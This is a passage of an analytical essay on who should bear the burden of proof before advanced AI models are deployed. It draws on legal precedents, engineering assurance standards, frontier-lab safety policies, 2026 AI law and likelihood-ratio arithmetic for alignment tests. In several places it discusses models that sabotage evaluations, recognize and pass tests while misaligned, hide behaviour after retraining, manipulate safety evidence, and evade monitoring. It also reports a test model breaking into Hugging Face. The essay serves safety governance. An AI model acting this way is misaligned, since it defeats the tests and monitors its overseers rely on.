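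REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, makes companies supply data about nearly every substance but prove safety only for those that look worst. It took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". A company must register safety data for any substance that it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and the data requirements rise at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The company needs approval, called authorization, only for listed substances "of very high concern". To get it, the company must show that it adequately controls the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. Authorities that want to restrict any other substance must show that its risk is unacceptable.

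Page's argument supports putting the burden of proof on the producer when wrongly clearing a product would do more harm than wrongly restricting it. The producer can also usually test the product most cheaply. But the producer designs the studies and needs them to come out well, so somebody else has to check them, which is expensive. REACH at first required officials to examine only 5 percent of registrations in each tonnage band, which the EU later raised to 20 percent.

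### Moving the burden in stages

In law, the party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of production is a separate duty to present evidence. Some legal tests shift the burden of production back and forth while the burden of persuasion stays with the same party.

The best-known test of this kind comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, and turned him down when he applied to be rehired. Under the test, a worker must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. That creates a presumption of discrimination. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason for the rejection. In this case, the company cited Green's part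 in illegal protests against it. The worker can still win by showing that the reason is a pretext.

An employer that stays silent after the first step loses. If it gives a reason and the court remains unsure, the worker loses, because the worker always has the burden of persuasion. The presumption mainly makes the employer explain itself, since the employer knows why it acted.

*United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a federal appeals court decision, applies a similar test to mergers. The government can create a presumption against a merger by showing that it would concentrate the market too much. The companies can rebut this by showing that market shares give a misleading picture of future competition, after which the government must produce more evidence. The court also said that the stronger the government's first showing, the more the companies must produce to rebut it. The companies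 in that case, two makers of underground drilling rigs, won despite high concentration figures, partly because the market was so small that shares swung widely and partly because the buyers were sophisticated.

### Grave allegations and the standard of proof

Civil courts sometimes decide very serious matters under a standard designed for ordinary disputes. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), the High Court of Australia ruled against a husband who sought a divorce on the ground of adultery. Justice Owen Dixon kept the civil standard but held that the seriousness of an allegation, its inherent unlikelihood and the gravity of the consequences all affect whether a court should be satisfied that it is true. A grave finding could not rest on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences."

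The British House of Lords rejected any heightened civil standard of proof in *Re B* (2008), a child protection case in which the judge could not decide whether a man had sexually abused a girl. The Lords held that a court must always decide whether the event more likely than not happened, however serious the allegation or its consequences. The court should consider how unlikely the event is, but serious events are not always unlikely. Baroness Hale gave the example that an animal seen in London's Regent's Park is probably a dog if it is on the grass where people walk their dogs, but may well be a lion if it is next to the zoo's lion enclosure and the door is open. Lord Hoffmann added that the law treats an unproved fact as not having happened, so the judge's suspicion could not count as evidence that the children were in danger.

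In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones, to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court thought the ordinary civil standard too weak for such a great loss of liberty. It also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, list deportation and the removal of parental rights among the other cases that require clear and convincing evidence.

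The rule in *Briginshaw*, that courts need stronger proof of graver allegations, would be a poor model for AI if it applied to people who raise concerns. Courts follow it because a wrong finding would seriously harm the accused. Delaying a release harms a company and its customers, but it doesn't imprison or shame an innocent person. If critics also needed stronger evidence for graver allegations, suspicions about the most dangerous problems would be the hardest to act on.

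*Re B* is also a bad fit, because a deployment decision is about future risk. A 10 percent chance that a model sabotaged its own evaluation is far too large to treat as zero. *Addington* is more useful because the Court chose its standard openly, after considering how much harm each kind of error would do and what the available evidence could prove.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a rule for acting under uncertainty, the precautionary principle. The weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, holds that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden, rather than the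 public.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction, because every option carries some risk. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and some patients may die if they are denied an untested drug. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Releasing an AI model could lead to a catastrophe, but holding it back could delay medical advances or let a more careless company take the lead.

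Defenders reply that a usable version of the precautionary principle needs a stated trigger and a proportionate remedy. The philosopher Daniel Steel develops this reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). On his account, a version of the principle specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence for it there must be, and what precaution to take, and it must not rule out that precaution. Suppose the trigger is a scientifically plausible route to an irreversible catastrophe. Releasing a very capable model might meet it, while a three-month delay normally would not, so the principle recommends the delay.

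That answers the paralysis objection in most cases. It does not help when waiting could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, because the trigger then applies to both options and the decision-maker has to go back to comparing the probability of catastrophe under each. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the decision still takes the cost of precautions into account.

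### A staged burden for a model

A rebuttable presumption that takes effect under specified conditions can be adapted to AI. Suppose a developer wants a new model to run training experiments on its successor overnight, with no one watching.

1. A capability finding creates a presumption of danger. If tests show that the model could tamper with the training without reviewers noticing, the developer must treat it as too dangerous for this job. Nobody has to show that the model is inclined to tamper.
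2. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the capability finding was wrong, that the model is not inclined to tamper, or that safeguards would stop it. As in *Baker Hughes*, a stronger finding calls for a stronger rebuttal.
3. A credible warning sign restores the presumption. An example would be a log from real work in which the model altered a test and concealed it.
4. While the matter is unresolved, the model keeps only the access that the evidence still supports. It might go on summarizing experiments but not run them.

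The capability thresholds in companies' own policies cover part of the first step. An unclear capability result should also create the presumption, since the developer is the one who can run more tests.

This design should differ from both court cases in one way, by moving the burden of persuasion to the developer. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, an employer can meet its burden by offering evidence of a reason for its action, even if the reason doesn't convince the court. A developer can easily write plausible reasons to think a model is safe, and under that rule any of them would return the burden to people who can't inspect the model.

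The further a developer's estimate of risk is below the tolerable limit, the stronger a warning sign must be to justify stopping. Suppose the limit for the probability of harmful misalignment is 0.1 percent, and the developer's evidence has lowered its estimate to 0.05 percent. A sign that is more than about twice as probable from a misaligned model as from an aligned one raises the estimate above the limit. If the estimate were 0.001 percent, the sign would have to be more than about 100 times as probable from a misaligned model. A developer that wants to avoid stopping for weak warning signs can gather more evidence than the standard requires.

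The developer has to explain the sign to rebut the presumption again, using evidence that would have looked different if the model were misaligned. Training the model until the behavior disappears does not explain the sign, since the model may only have learned to hide the behavior. Signs should also be specific enough to check, or opponents of a release could block it with vague complaints. Some of the most useful signs will come from employees, whose willingness to report them depends partly on whistleblower law.

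Missing tests have to count against developers, as they do against a drug company that skips a trial. Otherwise, developers could avoid warning signs by testing less. The design also needs an independent judge. If the executives who want to deploy a model also decide whether they have rebutted the presumption, the burden of proof does little to constrain them.

### Whether requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban

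Critics of putting the burden of proof on developers object that nobody can prove a model safe. Researchers do not agree on what a proof would look like, so a law requiring one would, if enforced literally, ban AI development. The critics think people who want a ban should argue for one openly.

A loosely enforced law might not be much better. Developers could submit thousands of pages that only a company with a large compliance department could produce. Or they could prove something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that a model never uses slurs. Strict rules might hold back careful developers while careless ones elsewhere went ahead.

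The usual reply is that "proof" here means evidence that meets a stated standard. The FDA regularly approves drugs that nobody has proved harmless. In *Benzene*, by contrast, OSHA wanted industry to prove that a safe level existed, in the lead opinion's words, "apparently beyond a shadow of a doubt". Hardly any company could have done that for a carcinogen. The standard of proof made that requirement severe, and a developer could bear the burden under a more realistic standard.

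But a standard that developers can always meet would be useless. The stakes should determine it, and for a very capable model in a dangerous role, existing methods may not be able to bring the probability of harmful misalignment below the tolerable level. The rule would then prohibit that use until someone found better evidence or tighter safeguards. The critics are right that this is a ban, but it would cover only one use of one model. The developer could still sell a weaker model, or use the same model where it could do little damage.

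If the law treated passing a fixed set of behavioral tests as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to work on training methods that prevent deception. Yet catching a capable model that is trying to deceive its testers may be harder than training one that doesn't try. A regulator should therefore also accept well-supported arguments about how a developer trained its model.

### Where AI law puts the burden in late 2026

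The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a rule quoted in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale. If the developer does not support its arguments well enough, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

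The developer clearly bears the burden of persuasion here, but the consequences of failing to meet it are modest. The developer takes on further duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing the risks it poses, but can sell the model without the Commission's approval.

The Commission has to act first to stop a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September it could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

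The standard for a temporary measure is low. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding (one that holds on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the AI Act. The Commission can also demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, much as a warning sign would in the staged design.

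How much these powers achieve depends on the Commission's capacity to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. It also summarizes an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

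California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report on them, but it does not require anyone to show that a model is safe. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

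California's law doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it sets no maximum level of risk. A developer with weak evidence can release its model if it reports that evidence honestly and follows its own plan. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and so has to initiate action against a developer.

New York came closer to a safety requirement and then dropped it. An earlier version of its RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Even that version left it to the attorney general to sue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

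The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mostly follows California's law. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version. Both legislatures wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but neither made this a duty that a court could enforce.

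A person injured by a model can also sue for negligence, but only after the harm has happened, and the injured person normally has to prove the case. Kierans and colleagues point out that following common practice is not a complete defense in American courts. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skips a cheap and informative safety test because its competitors do the same could face a similar argument.

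*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That blocking power could work like *Benzene*, with the burden of proof on the government, or like drug approval, with the burden on the developer.

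## Raising the requirement as capability grows

Even with a rule about who must prove what, someone must decide how much evidence to require for each new model. That amount depends on the tolerable probability, which can't be calculated without estimating the loss and the benefit, and a developer who makes those estimates in the week of a launch has strong reasons to be optimistic. Engineers in older industries use a cruder method that leaves less room for such optimism. They sort systems into a few levels by how bad a failure would be and set the requirements for each level before anyone builds the system.

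### Assurance levels in engineering

DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, has five levels. Safety analysts assign the level early in the design by asking what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, carries no requirements. The other four are in the table.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Failure rate allowed for the aircraft function, per flight hour | Objectives for the software team | Objectives that need an independent check |
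|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000, for reference only | 26 | 2 |

The failure rates come from the rules for whole aircraft functions, including hardware. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself, because nobody could check one. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, to show by testing with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

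The standard raises the rigor of the work instead. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every branch both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition in a compound decision, such as "wheels down and speed below 80 knots", can change the outcome by itself. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of its objectives, compared with 18 at level B. Much of the added assurance at level A comes from these independent checks.

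IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that works continuously, the permitted rate of dangerous failures falls tenfold with each level, from below 1 in 100,000 per hour at level 1 to below 1 in 100 million at level 4. The assessor must also be more independent as the level rises, from a separate person at the lowest level to a separate organization at the highest. For software, the standard prescribes methods of work, and engineers still disagree about how much the failure rate falls when those methods are more rigorous. AI developers also lack accident records like aviation's, so a series of increasingly careful tests would not by itself show that the risk was falling.

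Both standards set the level by the job a component does, so the same code could be level A in the flight controls and level D somewhere else.

British safety law works more like a sliding scale. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the cost of removing it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A 1974 statute requires the employer to prove this.

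The higher the risk, the further a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, mentions factors of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Suppose a monitoring system costs £1 million and would prevent £250,000 of expected harm. An employer could do without it at a factor of 2 but would have to install it at a factor of 10. The regulator also regards some risks as unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them, such as a chance of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public.

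If this rule applied to AI, a developer whose model already met the tolerable probability, and so was safe enough to deploy, would still have to add every safeguard whose cost was not grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevented.

### What Anthropic's policy calls for at each stage

AI developers have written policies with a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve, the first from September 2023. The steps in these policies are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or stronger arguments.

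The misalignment threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. The threshold applies only if these traits together make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Reliance and access depend on the job a model is given, so the threshold is partly tied to use, as DO-178C's levels are.

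Past this threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to need some combination of restrictions and code review that leave few opportunities for sabotage, tests showing that the models can't commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring of what the models do inside the company, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

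The demands rise again at the threshold for automated research, where AI could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress. The developer should then argue either that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, on purpose or by accident, or that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason. By then, AI systems may be producing much of the research the risk assessment depends on, and they may be good at deception. The policy therefore calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful look at whether models have manipulated key evidence.

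This last step requires a different kind of evidence, because further favorable analyses may add very little if the model under review helped write them. The developer needs evidence that the model had no chance to alter, such as tests that people designed and ran themselves or records on systems the model can't edit. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for concerning behavior by employees and models. That will help only if that AI is trustworthy too. The company also plans to run adversarial tests of its own auditing methods, which would show how often they miss a planted problem.

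As in aviation, the rigor of the work and the independence of the evidence increase with each step, but the policy sets no acceptable failure rate for any step. The demands above are also only recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic has committed to meeting them only in a few situations that depend on what competitors do. For its own models, it promises to describe their abilities, inclinations and monitoring in its Risk Reports, along with the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the recommendation on sabotage but does not guarantee that it will.

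Outside review also comes late. The policy requires it only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review before those conditions are met.

### From lists of safeguards to a strong argument

The first version of the policy, from 2023, was closer to an engineering standard. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Anthropic described the early levels in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would reach them.

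Anthropic moved away from this design in two stages. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests set in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. In February 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels, an approach it had found "overly rigid".

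It had also proved harder than Anthropic expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Some of the controls for the highest levels were more than a single company could achieve. A RAND report on protecting models from theft described its top security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the upper levels so that it could easily comply with them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

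There are good reasons to drop lists of required controls. Nobody in 2023 could have named the right controls for the models of 2026, and a company can install every control on a list and still be unsafe. Other dangerous industries already rely on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

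Outsiders lose the ability to check compliance. Anyone with access could see whether Anthropic had installed a listed control, but the policy doesn't define "strong," so a critic who finds the argument weak can't show that Anthropic has violated the policy. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It currently judges whether its own arguments are adequate, but thinks third parties should eventually do this.

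The criticism of the 2026 rewrite was mostly about Anthropic dropping its earlier commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. That may be right, but it doesn't affect whether lists are too rigid. A company could replace the lists with arguments and still promise to stop when it can't make such an argument.

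### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

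OpenAI's threshold for AI research is higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The baselines differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a company could probably cross Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

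Misalignment is not one of the three areas. OpenAI treats it as one way in which a capable model could cause harm, and it lists five claims that a developer might use to show that the danger is small:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new settings.
- It follows instructions reliably, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect harmful actions and stop them.
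- The system gives it no means of causing the harm, for example because it has no internet access.

"One or more" of these is enough, provided they address every plausible route to severe harm. That is flexible, but the five need very different evidence. To test oversight, red-teamers can train an agent to be as hostile as they like and count how often the monitors catch it. They don't need to know the real model's aims to get this result. The suggested evidence for good values includes past deployments that showed no significant sign of bad ones, but a model that hides its aims could produce the same record.

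OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is vague about how strong any of these claims must be. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a critical review of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse. The checking is also not very independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

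The 2025 version also removed two lower levels, Low and Medium, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critical review, argues that developers need to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. Lower levels can help with that even if they trigger no safeguards, because recording when models move from Low to Medium gives developers some warning of when the first High model will arrive.

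For models at the highest capability level, Critical, OpenAI's framework required only that further development halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But in August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in September. The company had to work out the standard for Critical models while one was already in training.

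Its replacement rules apply earlier. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and it put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered such evidence from smaller runs. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Full safety cases remain an aspiration, because OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organizes safeguards by stage, from research to internal and then external deployment. OpenAI does not seem to have published the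 revised framework by early December.

One reason for starting earlier is that a threshold works only if the developer judges capability correctly. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Under the British rule, a developer that wanted to skip such monitoring would have to show that this burden was grossly out of proportion to the risk.

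It is harder to tell whether the people applying OpenAI's rules have become more independent. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

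The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a different kind of threshold for misalignment, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. At that level, automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning may be enough. A model reaches the higher level when the company can't rule out the danger even with this monitoring.

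The advantage is that the requirement rises just when the existing evidence stops being good enough. But someone still has to notice when that happens, and the people who built the monitoring may be slow to conclude that it no longer works. The framework also left the safeguards for the higher level to future research, so its top step was as unspecified as OpenAI's.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any of the companies stated a numerical risk tolerance or named the capabilities at which they would pause development. The scores measure how closely the policies match established risk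 management, not how safe the companies are. They also predate the policy changes of 2026, but Anthropic's rewrite added no numerical risk tolerance and loosened the rule on pausing.

### How a threshold moves

Developers can also change their thresholds after adopting them. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has had at least five wordings in less than two years.

| Date | What counted as reaching the threshold | Anthropic's stated reason for the wording |
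|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate it |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of the general rewrite |
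| April 2026 | The rate of progress in overall AI capabilities doubles | Readers could take the old wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | As in April, but steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement |

Each reason is sensible by itself. The April wording is more precise, but it sets a higher bar than the reading it excluded, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithms together improve ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so AI would have to deliver an 81-fold improvement in one year. Anthropic did not regard the April change as significant, though it acknowledged in its changelog that some of the substance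 changed.

The July wording narrows the threshold further. Suppose AI systems do most of a company's research, and progress would fall to a third of its present rate without them. If progress with them is only steady, the company does not meet the acceleration test. It could still cross the threshold another way, if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost.

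Acceleration may be the wrong measure for misalignment risk. The policy reserves its strictest evidence requirements for this threshold because models might by then be able to manipulate the evidence. That risk depends on how much of the research the models do and how closely people check it, and both can change a lot while the overall pace of research stays the same. The March 2025 threshold, which was based on whether AI could do an entry-level researcher's job, was a more direct measure of that risk.

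Anthropic dropped the old threshold only two weeks after admitting, on February 10, 2026, that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. The timing looks bad, because reaching the threshold would have obliged the company to write an affirmative case about misalignment. But Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. The new misalignment threshold is also lower, since sabotage need only be plausible. So Anthropic had to make some argument about misalignment earlier than it otherwise might have, but the highest evidentiary standard and compulsory outside review now depend on a more distant trigger.

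In October 2024 Anthropic also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it then required more testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the ability at the level it first chose was less dangerous than it had feared.

Developers should correct mistaken thresholds, so a revision is not in itself a bad sign. Revisions deserve more suspicion if they come when a model is close to the threshold and nearly always move the threshold further away. Anthropic's changelog at least lets outsiders see such a pattern, and its board must approve each change. Developers could protect against this better by judging the next model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. If the results differ, the change was material, and the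 old requirement should apply until someone with no stake in the release has approved the new one.

### Fixed steps or a sliding scale

The required strength of evidence rises smoothly with the stakes ratio, according to the formula for the tolerable probability. Fixed steps can only approximate this. If one step covers every use with a stakes ratio between 1,000 and 100,000, uses at the top of the range need a standard 100 times stricter than uses at the bottom, so any single standard will be too strict for some or too lax for others. A small difference in stakes near a boundary can also greatly change the requirement, which gives developers a reason to argue that a model falls just below the boundary. More steps reduce the error but create more boundaries to argue about.

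A sliding scale matches the requirement to the stakes more closely than a fixed step does, but it is easier to manipulate. The required likelihood ratio is the stakes ratio (loss divided by benefit) multiplied by the prior odds of misalignment. A developer that wants to deploy could put the loss and the prior odds at a third of a fair estimate, and the benefit at three times a fair estimate. Each figure might be defensible given how uncertain these quantities are, but together they cut the required likelihood ratio to one twenty-seventh of what it should be. An outsider would have to challenge three judgments to show that anything was wrong. With a fixed step, the outsider only has to check whether the model reached the threshold and whether the company did what it had promised.

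British safety regulators combine the two, with a limit on tolerable risk and a sliding scale below it. A developer could similarly set a minimum body of evidence for each step and use the formula only to require more. An unusually dangerous use would then need more than the minimum, but an optimistic estimate of the benefit could not lower the requirement below it.

The evidence required should depend on the model's job as well as its abilities. A model that summarizes documents for people who will read them anyway might need only ordinary behavioral tests. Before letting the same model write code that a person reviews, the developer might also have to measure how often reviewers miss planted sabotage. Before letting it run unsupervised experiments on its successor, the developer should have to add evidence about the model's inclinations that the model could not have influenced, and an outside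 organization should check the whole case. The developer has to set each requirement before it has a model that must meet it, or it will end up writing the standard for a model it already wants to use.

The staged burden of proof can settle the remaining boundary disputes in advance, because it counts an unclear capability result against the developer. Anthropic took this approach when its biology results were ambiguous, and OpenAI did the same with Astra. The rule will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, and more often as abilities become harder to rule out. But it gives the developer a reason to build better tests, since the developer can avoid the stricter requirement only with a clear result.

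## Working out what the test results are worth

A test result is informative when aligned and misaligned models would tend to produce different results. The likelihood ratio measures how informative it is. If 99 percent of aligned models would pass a test and only 20 percent of misaligned ones would, a pass is about five times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. If 99 percent of both would pass, a pass provides no evidence of alignment, however much work went into the test.

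### A worked case

Suppose a developer thinks before testing that a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and can tolerate a 0.1 percent chance given the consequences of error. The odds of alignment start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 999 to 1, so the test results must be at least 111 times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned.

Passing the test above once multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by 4.95 and lowers the chance of misalignment to 2.2 percent. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality lowers it to 0.45 percent, and passing a third lowers it to 0.09 percent, which is low enough.

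Now suppose misaligned models often recognize the tests and behave well in them, so that 90 percent pass each one. Each pass then multiplies the odds of alignment by only 1.1, and the developer needs 50 passes instead of three. Requiring 50 straight passes would also hold back about 40 percent of aligned models, if they have a 1 percent chance of failing each test.

The table gives the number of passes needed for tests of different quality. It assumes independent tests and the same 10 percent starting point.

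| Misaligned models that pass each test | Likelihood ratio of one pass | Passes needed to reach 0.1% | Passes needed to reach 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.95 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 7 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 50 | 74 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 115 | 171 |
| 99% | 1.00 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

With good tests, meeting a limit ten times stricter takes only two more passes. If the tests get worse, the number of passes needed rises by far more than that.

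Failures are stronger evidence than passes. On the good test, 80 percent of misaligned models fail and 1 percent of aligned ones do, so a single failure raises the chance of misalignment from 10 percent to about 90 percent. The developer would then need six passes on fresh tests to bring it below 0.1 percent. If the developer instead patches the failed scenario, reruns it and reports the pass, the report leaves out the most informative result.

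### Tests that fail together

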